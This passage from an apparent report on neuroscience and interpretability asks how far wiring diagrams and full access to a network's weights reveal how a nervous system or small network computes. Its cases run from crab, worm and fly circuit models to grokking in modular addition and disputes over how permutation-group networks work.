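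Neither history shows how much time a theory saved or wasted, because no comparable group of researchers worked without one. Research on the fly shows why it helps to collect more data than a theory requires. The three-input detector uses one input on each side and one in the middle, but T4 has eight types of input, and Borst and colleagues ask what the others are for. Blocking Tm3 mainly affects responses to fast motion, which suggests one answer. But in one study, blocking Mi4 or Mi9 had no effect on the flies' directional behaviour, even though both have clear roles in the theory. Borst and colleagues warn that the block may not have worked, or that the experimenters may not have shown the flies a pattern for which those cells matter.

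## Whether a wiring diagram determines what a nervous system does

The wiring of the fly's motion detector showed researchers which cells might matter, but they still had to record from those cells to learn what each one did. Even a complete map of a whole brain may not make such recordings unnecessary, for two reasons. The same wiring can produce different behaviour when other properties of the neurons change. And circuits whose neurons have very different properties can behave almost identically, which biologists call degeneracy, so knowing both the wiring and the behaviour may not be enough to work out those properties.

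### Twenty million stomach circuits

Crabs and lobsters have a small circuit that makes stomach muscles contract in a fixed, repeating order. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes the usual simplified model, in which three cells inhibit one another through seven synapses and take turns firing bursts of spikes. In the paper's version, each cell has nine types of membrane current, and its behaviour depends on the conductance for each.

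Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested how precisely an animal has to set these properties. They chose a few versions of each of three cells, with different conductances, and a few strengths for each of seven synapses, then simulated every combination, about 20 million circuits in all. Many of the circuits produced a rhythm like the one in real animals, and some with nearly identical rhythms had very different synaptic strengths and conductances.

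Later models show how widely parameters can vary among circuits that produce similar output. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a set of simulated circuits that all start and stop their bursts in the same order, yet seven of their 15 parameters vary over more than 94% of the range the modellers allowed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains this variation by noting that a few numbers, such as the period and the timing of each burst, are enough to describe a rhythm, while a circuit has far more properties. The circuit model in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* has 31 conductances, so many combinations of them must produce the same output.

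Averaging measurements across animals can produce a combination of values that would not work in any of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that a circuit keeps its rhythm only if the product of two conductances, a and b, is close to 4. One crab has a = 1 and b = 4, another has a = 4 and b = 1, and both are healthy. The average crab has a = b = 2.5, which gives a product of 6.25 and no rhythm. Modelling the full range of each conductance but drawing the two values independently would also fail, because some simulated crabs would get 1 and 1 and others 4 and 4. Researchers have to measure a and b in the same animal to see how they vary together. Haspel and colleagues would face the same problem if they pooled measurements from thousands of worms.

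Animals that behave alike can also react differently to the same disturbance. Adding 1 to a in both crabs raises the product to 8 in one but only to 5 in the other. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), this is why changing a degenerate network's connections is an unreliable way to change its rhythm. But a disturbance is a good way for an experimenter to find differences that don't show in normal behaviour.

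Degeneracy means that many settings can give the same rhythm, so a modeller who knows the wiring may not need the exact value of everything else. But a standard connectome maps synapses and contains little information about the currents inside each cell. In the simulations of the crab circuit, the rhythm was more sensitive to changes in those currents than to changes in the synapses. The same connections can also support several rhythms, because chemicals called neuromodulators alter how neurons and synapses respond.

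### The worm after forty years

The 1986 wiring diagram of *C. elegans* had a large gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the body. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that earlier attempts to fill the gap assumed that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the others. By 2025, researchers had completely mapped nine worms, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), so missing connections are no longer a good explanation for a model's failure.

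Some models reproduce particular behaviours. In the 2010s the OpenWorm project combined the wiring with simulated ion channels and a simulated body. A newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, links the nervous system and the body in a loop, so that the worm's movements affect what its neurons do next. But Schons describes these models' behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. The models are a long way from the lifelike simulated worm that Haspel and colleagues want.

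A model can fail in this way because its body is wrong or because the modellers guessed badly about the neurons. Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested the wiring more directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons respond to light, glow more brightly when active, and carry coloured markers that identify them. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds with a short laser pulse, and filmed how the other neurons in the head reacted. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the response was reliable enough to pass a strict statistical test.

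Two neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to affect each other than two neurons several steps apart in the wiring diagram. But in a large fraction of the directly wired pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably produced no response in the other.

Counting direct synapses is a crude way to predict a response, because a signal can travel from one neuron to another by many indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from the genes active in the two cells, and used common assumptions for the rest. A standard measure of how well such a model fits is

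R² = 1 − Σ(y − p)² / Σ(y − m)²

where y is a measured response, p is the model's prediction for it, and m is the average of all the measured responses. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0. The worm model scored below 0.

The poor match may have come from wrong guesses about the strengths and signs of the synapses. The neuron AFD, for instance, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but in practice excites it with another. So Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections missing from the wiring diagram. The match improved but was still poor. This is stronger evidence against relying on wiring alone than the first comparison, because wrong guesses about strength or sign can't explain the result.

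Part of the remaining difference came from signals that travel outside the wiring. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. In 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the measurements matched the wiring somewhat better. For example, a neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four connectomes.

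Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through chemicals drifting outside synapses. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as those between other pairs, and some took less than a second. This counts against davidad's argument that such chemicals are too slow for quick reactions, at least in a worm. But the worm is only a millimetre long, so the distances are tiny, and Randi and colleagues say that neuropeptides may be slower or weaker in larger brains.

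The experiment has weaknesses. The genetic changes left the worms sluggish, so their neurons may not behave normally either. Treated animals moved at an average of 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal ones. The researchers stimulated only one neuron at a time, and their simulation may have used the wrong assumptions about timing. But the silent synapses and the responses to RID do not depend on the simulation. The agreement was also still poor in the mutants, so neuropeptides cannot be the whole explanation.

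Randi and colleagues tried to predict which neurons would be active together in an undisturbed worm. Synapse counts predicted this badly, the simulation based on wiring did a little better, and a simulation based on the measured responses did best. Modellers have started to test their models against the atlas. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates simulated neurons one by one and compares the responses with the measured ones.

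### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Wiring looks much more useful in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons using little more than the connectome and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. They used the same simple equations for every neuron. If v is a neuron's voltage above its resting level and g is the input it is receiving, then

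dv/dt = (g − v)/T

dg/dt = −g/τ

T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds, so the input fades quickly while the voltage responds slowly. When a neuron fires, g in each cell it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the neuron is excitatory, or falls by that amount if it is inhibitory. A cell fires when v reaches 7 millivolts, and then v resets to 0. The 0.275 was the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier work on flies.

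These equations imply that a single spike raises the voltage of a resting cell by at most about 16% of the jump in g. To make that cell fire, one spike therefore needs to arrive through at least just over 160 synapses. With weaker connections, several spikes have to arrive close together, so a cell's response depends on the combined activity of its inputs.

The first tests were about feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made MN9 fire in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs. The response must therefore depend on the fly's particular wiring, and not just on having a brain-sized network of these simple cells.

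Next they took 106 types of cell from the region that controls feeding and activated each type in living flies, using light. The model had predicted which types would make MN9 fire:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that they would not | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types (95%). Predicting no movement every time would have been correct for 92 (87%), because most types don't move the proboscis. More impressively, the model identified ten of the 14 types that do, with only one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding these 106 types.

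Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e inhibit feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions, although researchers had previously suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model also predicted that, of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, only JO-CE would activate a particular cell in a grooming circuit. Recordings confirmed this, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate the cell, since JO-CE connects to it through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78. In the simulation, JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, and silencing these three allows JO-F to activate it, but nobody had yet tested this in a fly.

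Most of the failures have clear causes. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron usually has no effect. The model therefore cannot reproduce the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which in a real fly seems to trigger feeding by silencing a neuron that suppresses the response. The model also failed to predict the involvement of a cell type called Usnea, whose role probably depends on neuropeptides.

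The model also has no way to represent hunger, although a well-fed fly may ignore sugar that would make a hungry one extend its proboscis. Shiu and colleagues add that it leaves out direct electrical connections between cells, differences in neuron shape, and long-range chemical signals.

The fly and worm results are broadly compatible. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond or a movement would happen, in two circuits that were already well studied. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, including many with no obvious shared function. A simple model can correctly predict the main route from sugar to the proboscis and still do badly on that broader test. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm study as a reason to expect poor predictions wherever neurons communicate outside synapses.

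The researchers also knew in advance which neurons respond to sugar, which respond to touch and which move the proboscis. They needed that knowledge to choose which neurons to activate and which to watch. They learned a great deal from the wiring about what happens in between, but someone given the same 127,400 neurons without labels would not know which ones to choose.

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the connections of six cell types in the fly's connectome to predict that they help the fly see shapes, and that each responds to edges at a particular angle. Researchers can test this with recordings. Nobody had told him to look for this function, but he relied on what vision scientists already knew about cells in other animals, which also respond to edges at particular angles.

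### Adding a task to the wiring

Researchers can also use their knowledge of function to fill in what the map leaves out. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, describes a simulation of the fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not each type's response speed and resting voltage, or the strength of a synapse between two given types. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

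To find the 734 numbers, the team trained the network to detect motion in video, much as engineers train artificial neural networks. They used no recordings of neurons during training. Because different values might detect motion equally well, they trained 50 networks from different starting points and compared the best ten with 26 earlier studies of real flies.

The typical network had the right preference for light or dark in all 32 cell types whose preference was known. It also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to one direction of motion and that the cells feeding them do not, which neuroscientists had taken decades to find out.

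Lappalainen and colleagues then removed different parts of the information to see what each had contributed:

| What the networks had | Light or dark preference | Whether a cell is selective for direction | Which direction it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training on motion | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, random values, no training | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Training, signs and connections between neurons, but no synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
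| Training, but only which types of cell connect | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Wiring alone was therefore enough to predict a fairly simple property, whether a cell prefers light or dark. This depends largely on the number of inhibitory steps between the eye and the cell, because each one reverses the signal. Direction depends on timing, which a map of synapses does not show, so the networks had to learn it from the task. But training on the task did not make up for a less detailed map, since networks given only which types of cell connect did badly.

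The team also tried using fewer cell types. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and the four of T5 into another, did not make the predictions worse. Merging all 37 excitatory types into one and all 22 inhibitory types into another made the predictions as bad as those from random values. The broader grouping might be enough for someone who only wants to know whether an area is active, but it loses the differences in timing that T4 needs.

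The 50 networks did not all find the same solution, even with the full wiring and the task specified. One subtype of T4 cell responds to upward motion in a real fly. In some networks it preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in the rest it had no preference. Networks with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the task, but only slightly, at 5.297 against 5.316 for those that preferred downward motion. In the downward group, two of the cells that feed T4, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped roles, so that Mi9 responded to light and Mi4 to dark.

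If a researcher makes a single recording to find which direction the T4 cell prefers and discards every network that disagrees, the remaining networks give Mi4 and Mi9 their correct roles, although nobody recorded from either. Without that recording, someone who trained only one network could easily have reached a plausible but mistaken account of how the circuit works. *ApproxBrain* (2026) similarly warns about claims that a small set of neurons is enough for a behaviour, because a result from one set of parameter values may be an accident of those values.

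Training worked well partly because biological neurons connect to only a small share of the others. Lappalainen and colleagues showed this with artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They gave a second network the same connections as the first, but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. The activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 when each network had 10% of all possible connections, but only 0.38 when each had 80%. When the second network also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however many connections there were. Better estimates of each synapse's strength could therefore help considerably in more densely wired circuits.

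This approach depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Researchers had good reason to train this network on motion, although the visual system has other jobs too. For a circuit deep in the brain, they might have to try many tasks. These results support the weak form of the function-first view, because an account of function made the same map much more informative. They do not show that the task had to come first, since researchers used the wiring and the task together.

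### Known connections, unknown neurons

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the same problem more generally. They asked how much a complete wiring diagram determines when the properties of individual neurons are unknown, and how many neurons someone would have to record to make up the difference. A minimal version of such a network is

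dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼ gⱼ xⱼ, summed over j

Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and gⱼ is the gain of neuron j, meaning how strongly its output rises with its activity. A perfect connectome would give every Wᵢⱼ but none of the gains.

Suppose two neurons excite each other and both connections have a strength of 1. A brief input makes them active and then stops. What happens next depends on the gains:

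| Gain of neuron 1 | Gain of neuron 2 | What happens after the input stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Activity dies away |
| 1 | 1 | Activity persists, equal in both neurons |
| 2 | 0.5 | Activity persists, twice as high in neuron 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Activity grows |

The wiring is the same in every case, but the circuit could store a memory only if its activity persists. In this example, activity persists whenever the two gains multiply to 1, so different pairs of gains can also produce the same kind of behaviour, as different conductances did in the crab.

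Recordings narrow the possibilities. If an investigator records neuron 1 and sees its activity settle at a steady level, the gains must multiply to 1. The investigator can then infer, without recording neuron 2, that its activity also persists. One measurement of neuron 2 would show the level of that activity.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar did this with much larger simulated networks. One network, the teacher, stood for the brain. They gave a second network, the student, the teacher's connections but not its gains or other single-neuron properties. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and then checked how well it predicted the activity of the others. Two of the teachers used real connectomes, one from the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and one from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

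After training on recordings from only a small number of neurons, the student predicted the unrecorded ones well above chance. How many recordings it needed depended on the number of separate patterns in the activity, not on the number of neurons. If the activity of a thousand neurons is always a mixture of three patterns, a few well-chosen recordings can show how much of each is present. Students without the wiring failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. But *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that the wiring was often not enough by itself, even when the network also had to perform a particular task.

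This is encouraging, because nobody can yet record every neuron in a large brain. However, the student and the teacher followed the same kind of equations, and the teacher's neurons communicated only through connections that were also included in the student. That second condition fails in a real worm whenever a neuron like RID releases a neuropeptide. If a student were trained on recordings from a real animal, its gains might be fitted to make up for the missing signals, and its predictions might then fail when conditions changed.

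A similar problem arises when modellers have recordings but too little biological structure. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested networks trained to reproduce recordings from mouse cortex. General-purpose networks, which most such models are, poorly predicted what would happen when experimenters used light to switch neurons on or off. Networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells and realistic spikes did better.

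### What researchers can measure now

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe a growing gap between maps and recordings. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 a neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Recordings have improved too, but no one has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Schons gives these figures for the main laboratory species:

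| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded at once | Complete wiring diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 50% | 9 |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80% | None finished |
| Fruit fly | More than 100,000 | 1% | 2 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 2% | None |

The percentages come from the largest recordings with single-cell resolution, many of which are too slow or too short for modelling. Researchers have the complete wiring of a fly brain but can record very little of its activity at a time. They can record most of the zebrafish brain, but its wiring diagram is unfinished. Mapping a mouse neuron still costs more than $1,000, so mapping a whole mouse brain would cost over $70 billion.

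If Beiran and Litwin-Kumar are right, recording 1% of a fly's neurons may be enough for a circuit whose activity follows a few simple patterns. But they would have to be the right neurons, and the recordings and the wiring diagram would ideally come from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues say such matched data are exceptionally rare.

Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as an open question which biological details a faithful model needs. They propose to collect as much data as possible from individual worms, flies and young zebrafish, build models, and see which data improve the predictions. Although the plan begins with extensive measurement, it would also show what future researchers could safely leave out. Shiu, whose fly model leaves out a great deal of biological detail, is one of Zanichelli's four co-authors.

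### A test of wiring alone

Wiring may still be enough for some nervous systems, or for some questions about them. To show that it is enough for a whole animal, modellers would have to build a simulation from the connectome and fix every other parameter in advance, without using recordings from that species or training on a task. They would then have to predict how neurons throughout the brain respond when experimenters stimulate or silence untried combinations of cells. The predictions would have to match the measurements about as closely as repeated measurements match each other.

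The result would be convincing if shuffling the wiring ruined the predictions, as it did for Shiu and colleagues, and if a model given the same wiring plus recordings, gene activity or a task did no better. If that second model did much better, the extra information must have supplied something the wiring lacked. The worm is the obvious animal to start with, because researchers could stimulate its neurons, map the same individual afterwards and repeat the procedure in other worms.

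A simulated animal that moves convincingly would be weaker evidence. NeuroMechFly, a detailed digital body of a fruit fly, can walk, groom and steer in flight, but Schons explained in 2025 that its controllers were a mixture of methods inspired by biology and that its developers had not yet connected it to simulated neurons. Once someone connects a body like this to a connectome, a video will not show how much of the walking comes from the wiring and how much from the controller. The shuffling test would help here too, because if the fly walks just as well with its connections scrambled, the walking comes from the controller.

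Hunger would be a particularly good test. A fly's response to sugar can change within hours, probably without much change in its wiring, so a model built only from a connectome would have to predict the same response before and after a meal. Someone who thinks that wiring suffices could reasonably reply that hunger is an input, like the taste of sugar, and should be simulated as one. But the modeller would then have to know which neurons respond to hunger and how it affects them, and today's connectomes do not show that.

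## Whether reading every weight reveals the algorithm of a small neural network

Modellers of the worm and the fly can attribute a failed prediction to something nobody has measured, such as a neuropeptide or a neuron's gain. People who study artificial networks can't, because they can read every weight, record every activation, change any number and repeat the experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox that researchers know essentially everything about these networks at Marr's implementation level but typically can't say how a network does its task.

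The 6502 simulator supplied equally complete data, but engineers had designed the chip and could check the answers. Nobody designs the weights of a trained network, so researchers have practised on very small networks that do one mathematical task, where they know what the network computes and only have to find out how.

### Adding on a circle

The best-known success involves a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. A transformer is the type of network behind large language models, but this one had only a little over 200,000 weights. For each input, it looks up a list of 128 learned numbers, called an embedding. An attention layer combines the two embeddings,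 and 512 units process the result. A final set of weights then scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the network outputs the one with the highest score.

The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized these and got almost all the others wrong. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the same data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

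Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Let k be a whole number, called a frequency, and let w be 2πk/113. The embedding represents the input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which together give a point on a circle, and it represents b in the same way. The next layers combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

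sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The final weights then give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct c gets the highest score. The network doesn't need a separate step for the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

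A clock with seven hours is small enough to work through by hand. The sum 5 + 4 should give 2. When k is 1, each number is 51.4° further round than the last, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. Those are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle. The candidate answers then score as follows:

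| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, but adding the scores increases its lead because different wrong answers score well at different frequencies. This matters more with 113 numbers, where a single frequency would give the correct answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

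Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's error much larger. Keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. They also found ten directions in the activity of the 512 units, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that seemed to carry the whole answer. Deleting those ten raised the error to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Finally, they replaced the activations of 433 units with the simple formulas their account assigned them, which raised the error by only 3%.

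These are stronger tests than the lesions of the 6502, because Nanda and colleagues had predicted which changes would do damage and which would not. One weakness is that the patterns they removed exist only across the table of all possible inputs, so they had to run every input and then alter the results. Neel Nanda conceded on the podcast AXRP (2023) that this is a "kind of weird thing to do" and that people could reasonably object to it.

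The account also helped them interpret puzzling measurements. Accuracy on unseen pairs appears to jump suddenly, but tracking the five frequencies separately showed that the circular algorithm had been developing since about pass 1,400. The jump came after pass 9,400, when the network was getting rid of what it had memorized. Anyone could have recorded the weights throughout training, but would have had no reason to calculate this quantity without knowing about the five frequencies.

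### Recognizing the mathematics

Nanda told AXRP that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, then spent another week or two refining his account. He said the algorithm was "emphatically not obvious in foresight", though he knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with it independently.

The weights provided the first clue. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda's earlier write-up, reports that most activations rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. That suggested using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a mixture of waves without losing information. In this form, all but six of the 56 possible frequencies nearly disappeared from the embedding. Nanda still had to know some trigonometry to see why a network would multiply waves together in order to add.

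He also had the advantage of knowing that the inputs were numbers, and he looked at them in numerical order. If someone had given him the same weights with the inputs in random order, he would have seen no waves.

Researchers who studied multiplication had nearly the same problem. Earlier work had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number use every frequency, which made their algorithm look much messier than the one for addition. In a workshop paper, *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) argues that it looked messy because the numbers were in the wrong order. Multiplying numbers becomes adding their exponents if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 2 × 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder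 of 1 when divided by 7.

Nguyen trained a network like Nanda's to multiply modulo 113 and analysed the same weights in both orders:

| | Numerical order | Order of powers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Units mainly tuned to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

This is probably the clearest example in the report so far of a functional account turning apparent noise into a readable measurement. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸² ways to order 112 numbers, too many to find the right one by trying them at random. Someone with only the table of correct answers could find it without a theory, by picking a number, repeatedly multiplying by it and writing down the sequence. In this case the missing information was in the network's behaviour, where Krakauer and colleagues would have advised looking.

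Nguyen's evidence consists of patterns in the embedding and the units. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, Nguyen did not remove the patterns to see whether the network failed. The mechanism appeared in only about 80% of training runs from different random starts.

Knowing the mathematics of a task can also lead a researcher to expect the wrong algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues in which a language model used the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and ordinary sums, where a researcher might expect it to use a circle of 12 for months and a circle of seven for weekdays.

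### The clock and the pizza

Even on the original task, similar networks may not all use the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and seemed to use Nanda's method, which they named the Clock. The other had fixed attention, so it had no easy way to multiply two inputs. They concluded that it used a different method, which they named the Pizza.

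The Pizza method averages two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, and their midpoint lies towards 3, as does the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 11, which also add up to 6 on the clock, lies towards 9. All pairs that add up to 6 have their midpoints on the line between 3 and 9, and every other sum has its own line through the centre. The network therefore only has to determine which thin slice of the pizza contains the midpoint.

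The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all at the centre, although the sums are different. This gives a prediction that distinguishes the two methods. With a single frequency, the scores should be

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

In the Pizza formula, the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues took the network with fixed attention, kept one circle and deleted the others. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because pairs opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

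In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that Zhong's networks use two different algorithms for the same task. They downloaded the trained networks and analysed all the units with the same frequency together. In both networks, the totals going into these units formed the same flat disc, which is the shape the Pizza method produces. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in networks trained in the usual ways. A related paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), proposes one general algorithm for all these networks.

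Both sides had the same complete set of weights, and they disagree partly because they compared different things. Zhong and colleagues mainly compared the final scores, which differed clearly between the two networks, while their critics compared the inputs to the units halfway through. Two networks can share a first step and still finish differently. Whether such networks use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include, which more measurements won't settle.

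### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them, a and b, and has to output the single permutation equivalent to doing b and then a. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a typical set-up, which uses 40% of the 14,400 pairs for training and the other 8,640 for testing. The test pairs the same permutations in new ways, so the network can pass only by learning the rule.

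In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A matrix, or grid of numbers, can represent each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The simplest version is a five-by-five matrix with a 1 linking each object's old place to its new one and 0 everywhere else. The sum of the diagonal is then the number of objects that stay where they are. In their account, the network scores a candidate c by, in effect, undoing c, doing b and then a, and calculating this sum. If c is correct, every object returns to its place and the score is 5. Any wrong answer leaves at least two objects out of place, so it scores 3 or less.

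Chughtai and colleagues' main network represented each permutation with a four-by-four matrix that carries the same information as the permutation, plus a number that shows whether the permutation is made of an even or odd number of swaps. The matrices and this number explained about 85% of the variation in the network's scores, and using them alone reduced its error on unseen pairs by 70%. The embeddings used only 17 of up to 120 possible independent directions, which matches the 16 entries of the matrix and the one extra number. The account also covers modular addition, where the matrices are rotations. However, networks trained from different random starts learned different sets of matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general method is the same across networks but the details are arbitrary, so studying one network can't reveal them all.

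Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found no need for matrix multiplication. In their account, units respond to cosets, which are certain equal-sized families of permutations, such as the 24 that move object 1 to place 3. Suppose b moves object 1 to place 3, and a moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5. The combined permutation then moves object 1 to place 5, which rules out all but 24 of the 120 possible answers. A few more facts of this kind identify the answer.

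The two accounts are hard to tell apart in the embeddings. Each entry in a five-by-five permutation matrix is 1 if the permutation moves a particular object to a particular place and 0 if it doesn't, so it also records whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. A researcher looking for either matrices or cosets will correctly find them in the embeddings, and the remaining question is what the units do with that information.

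Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues tried to settle this in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) by turning explanations into mathematical proofs. Running all 14,400 pairs gives the network's exact accuracy. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less calculation, because the explanation shows which cases must come out alike. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof has to assume the worst case for the missing part, and may guarantee only that accuracy is at least zero.

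Both earlier accounts were incomplete by this standard, since Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either alone. They found further structure in the weights that partly unites the two accounts, and this gave strong guarantees for many but not all of their networks. Their test is stricter than ablation because it counts everything the explanation leaves out. An incomplete explanation can still look convincing, as Chughtai and colleagues' did when it passed several ablation tests.

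### When several algorithms fit the same weights

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, is the most common definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The definition extends the earlier condition for a valid coarse-graining to experiments. A researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with part of the network's activity. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the paired activity in the network.

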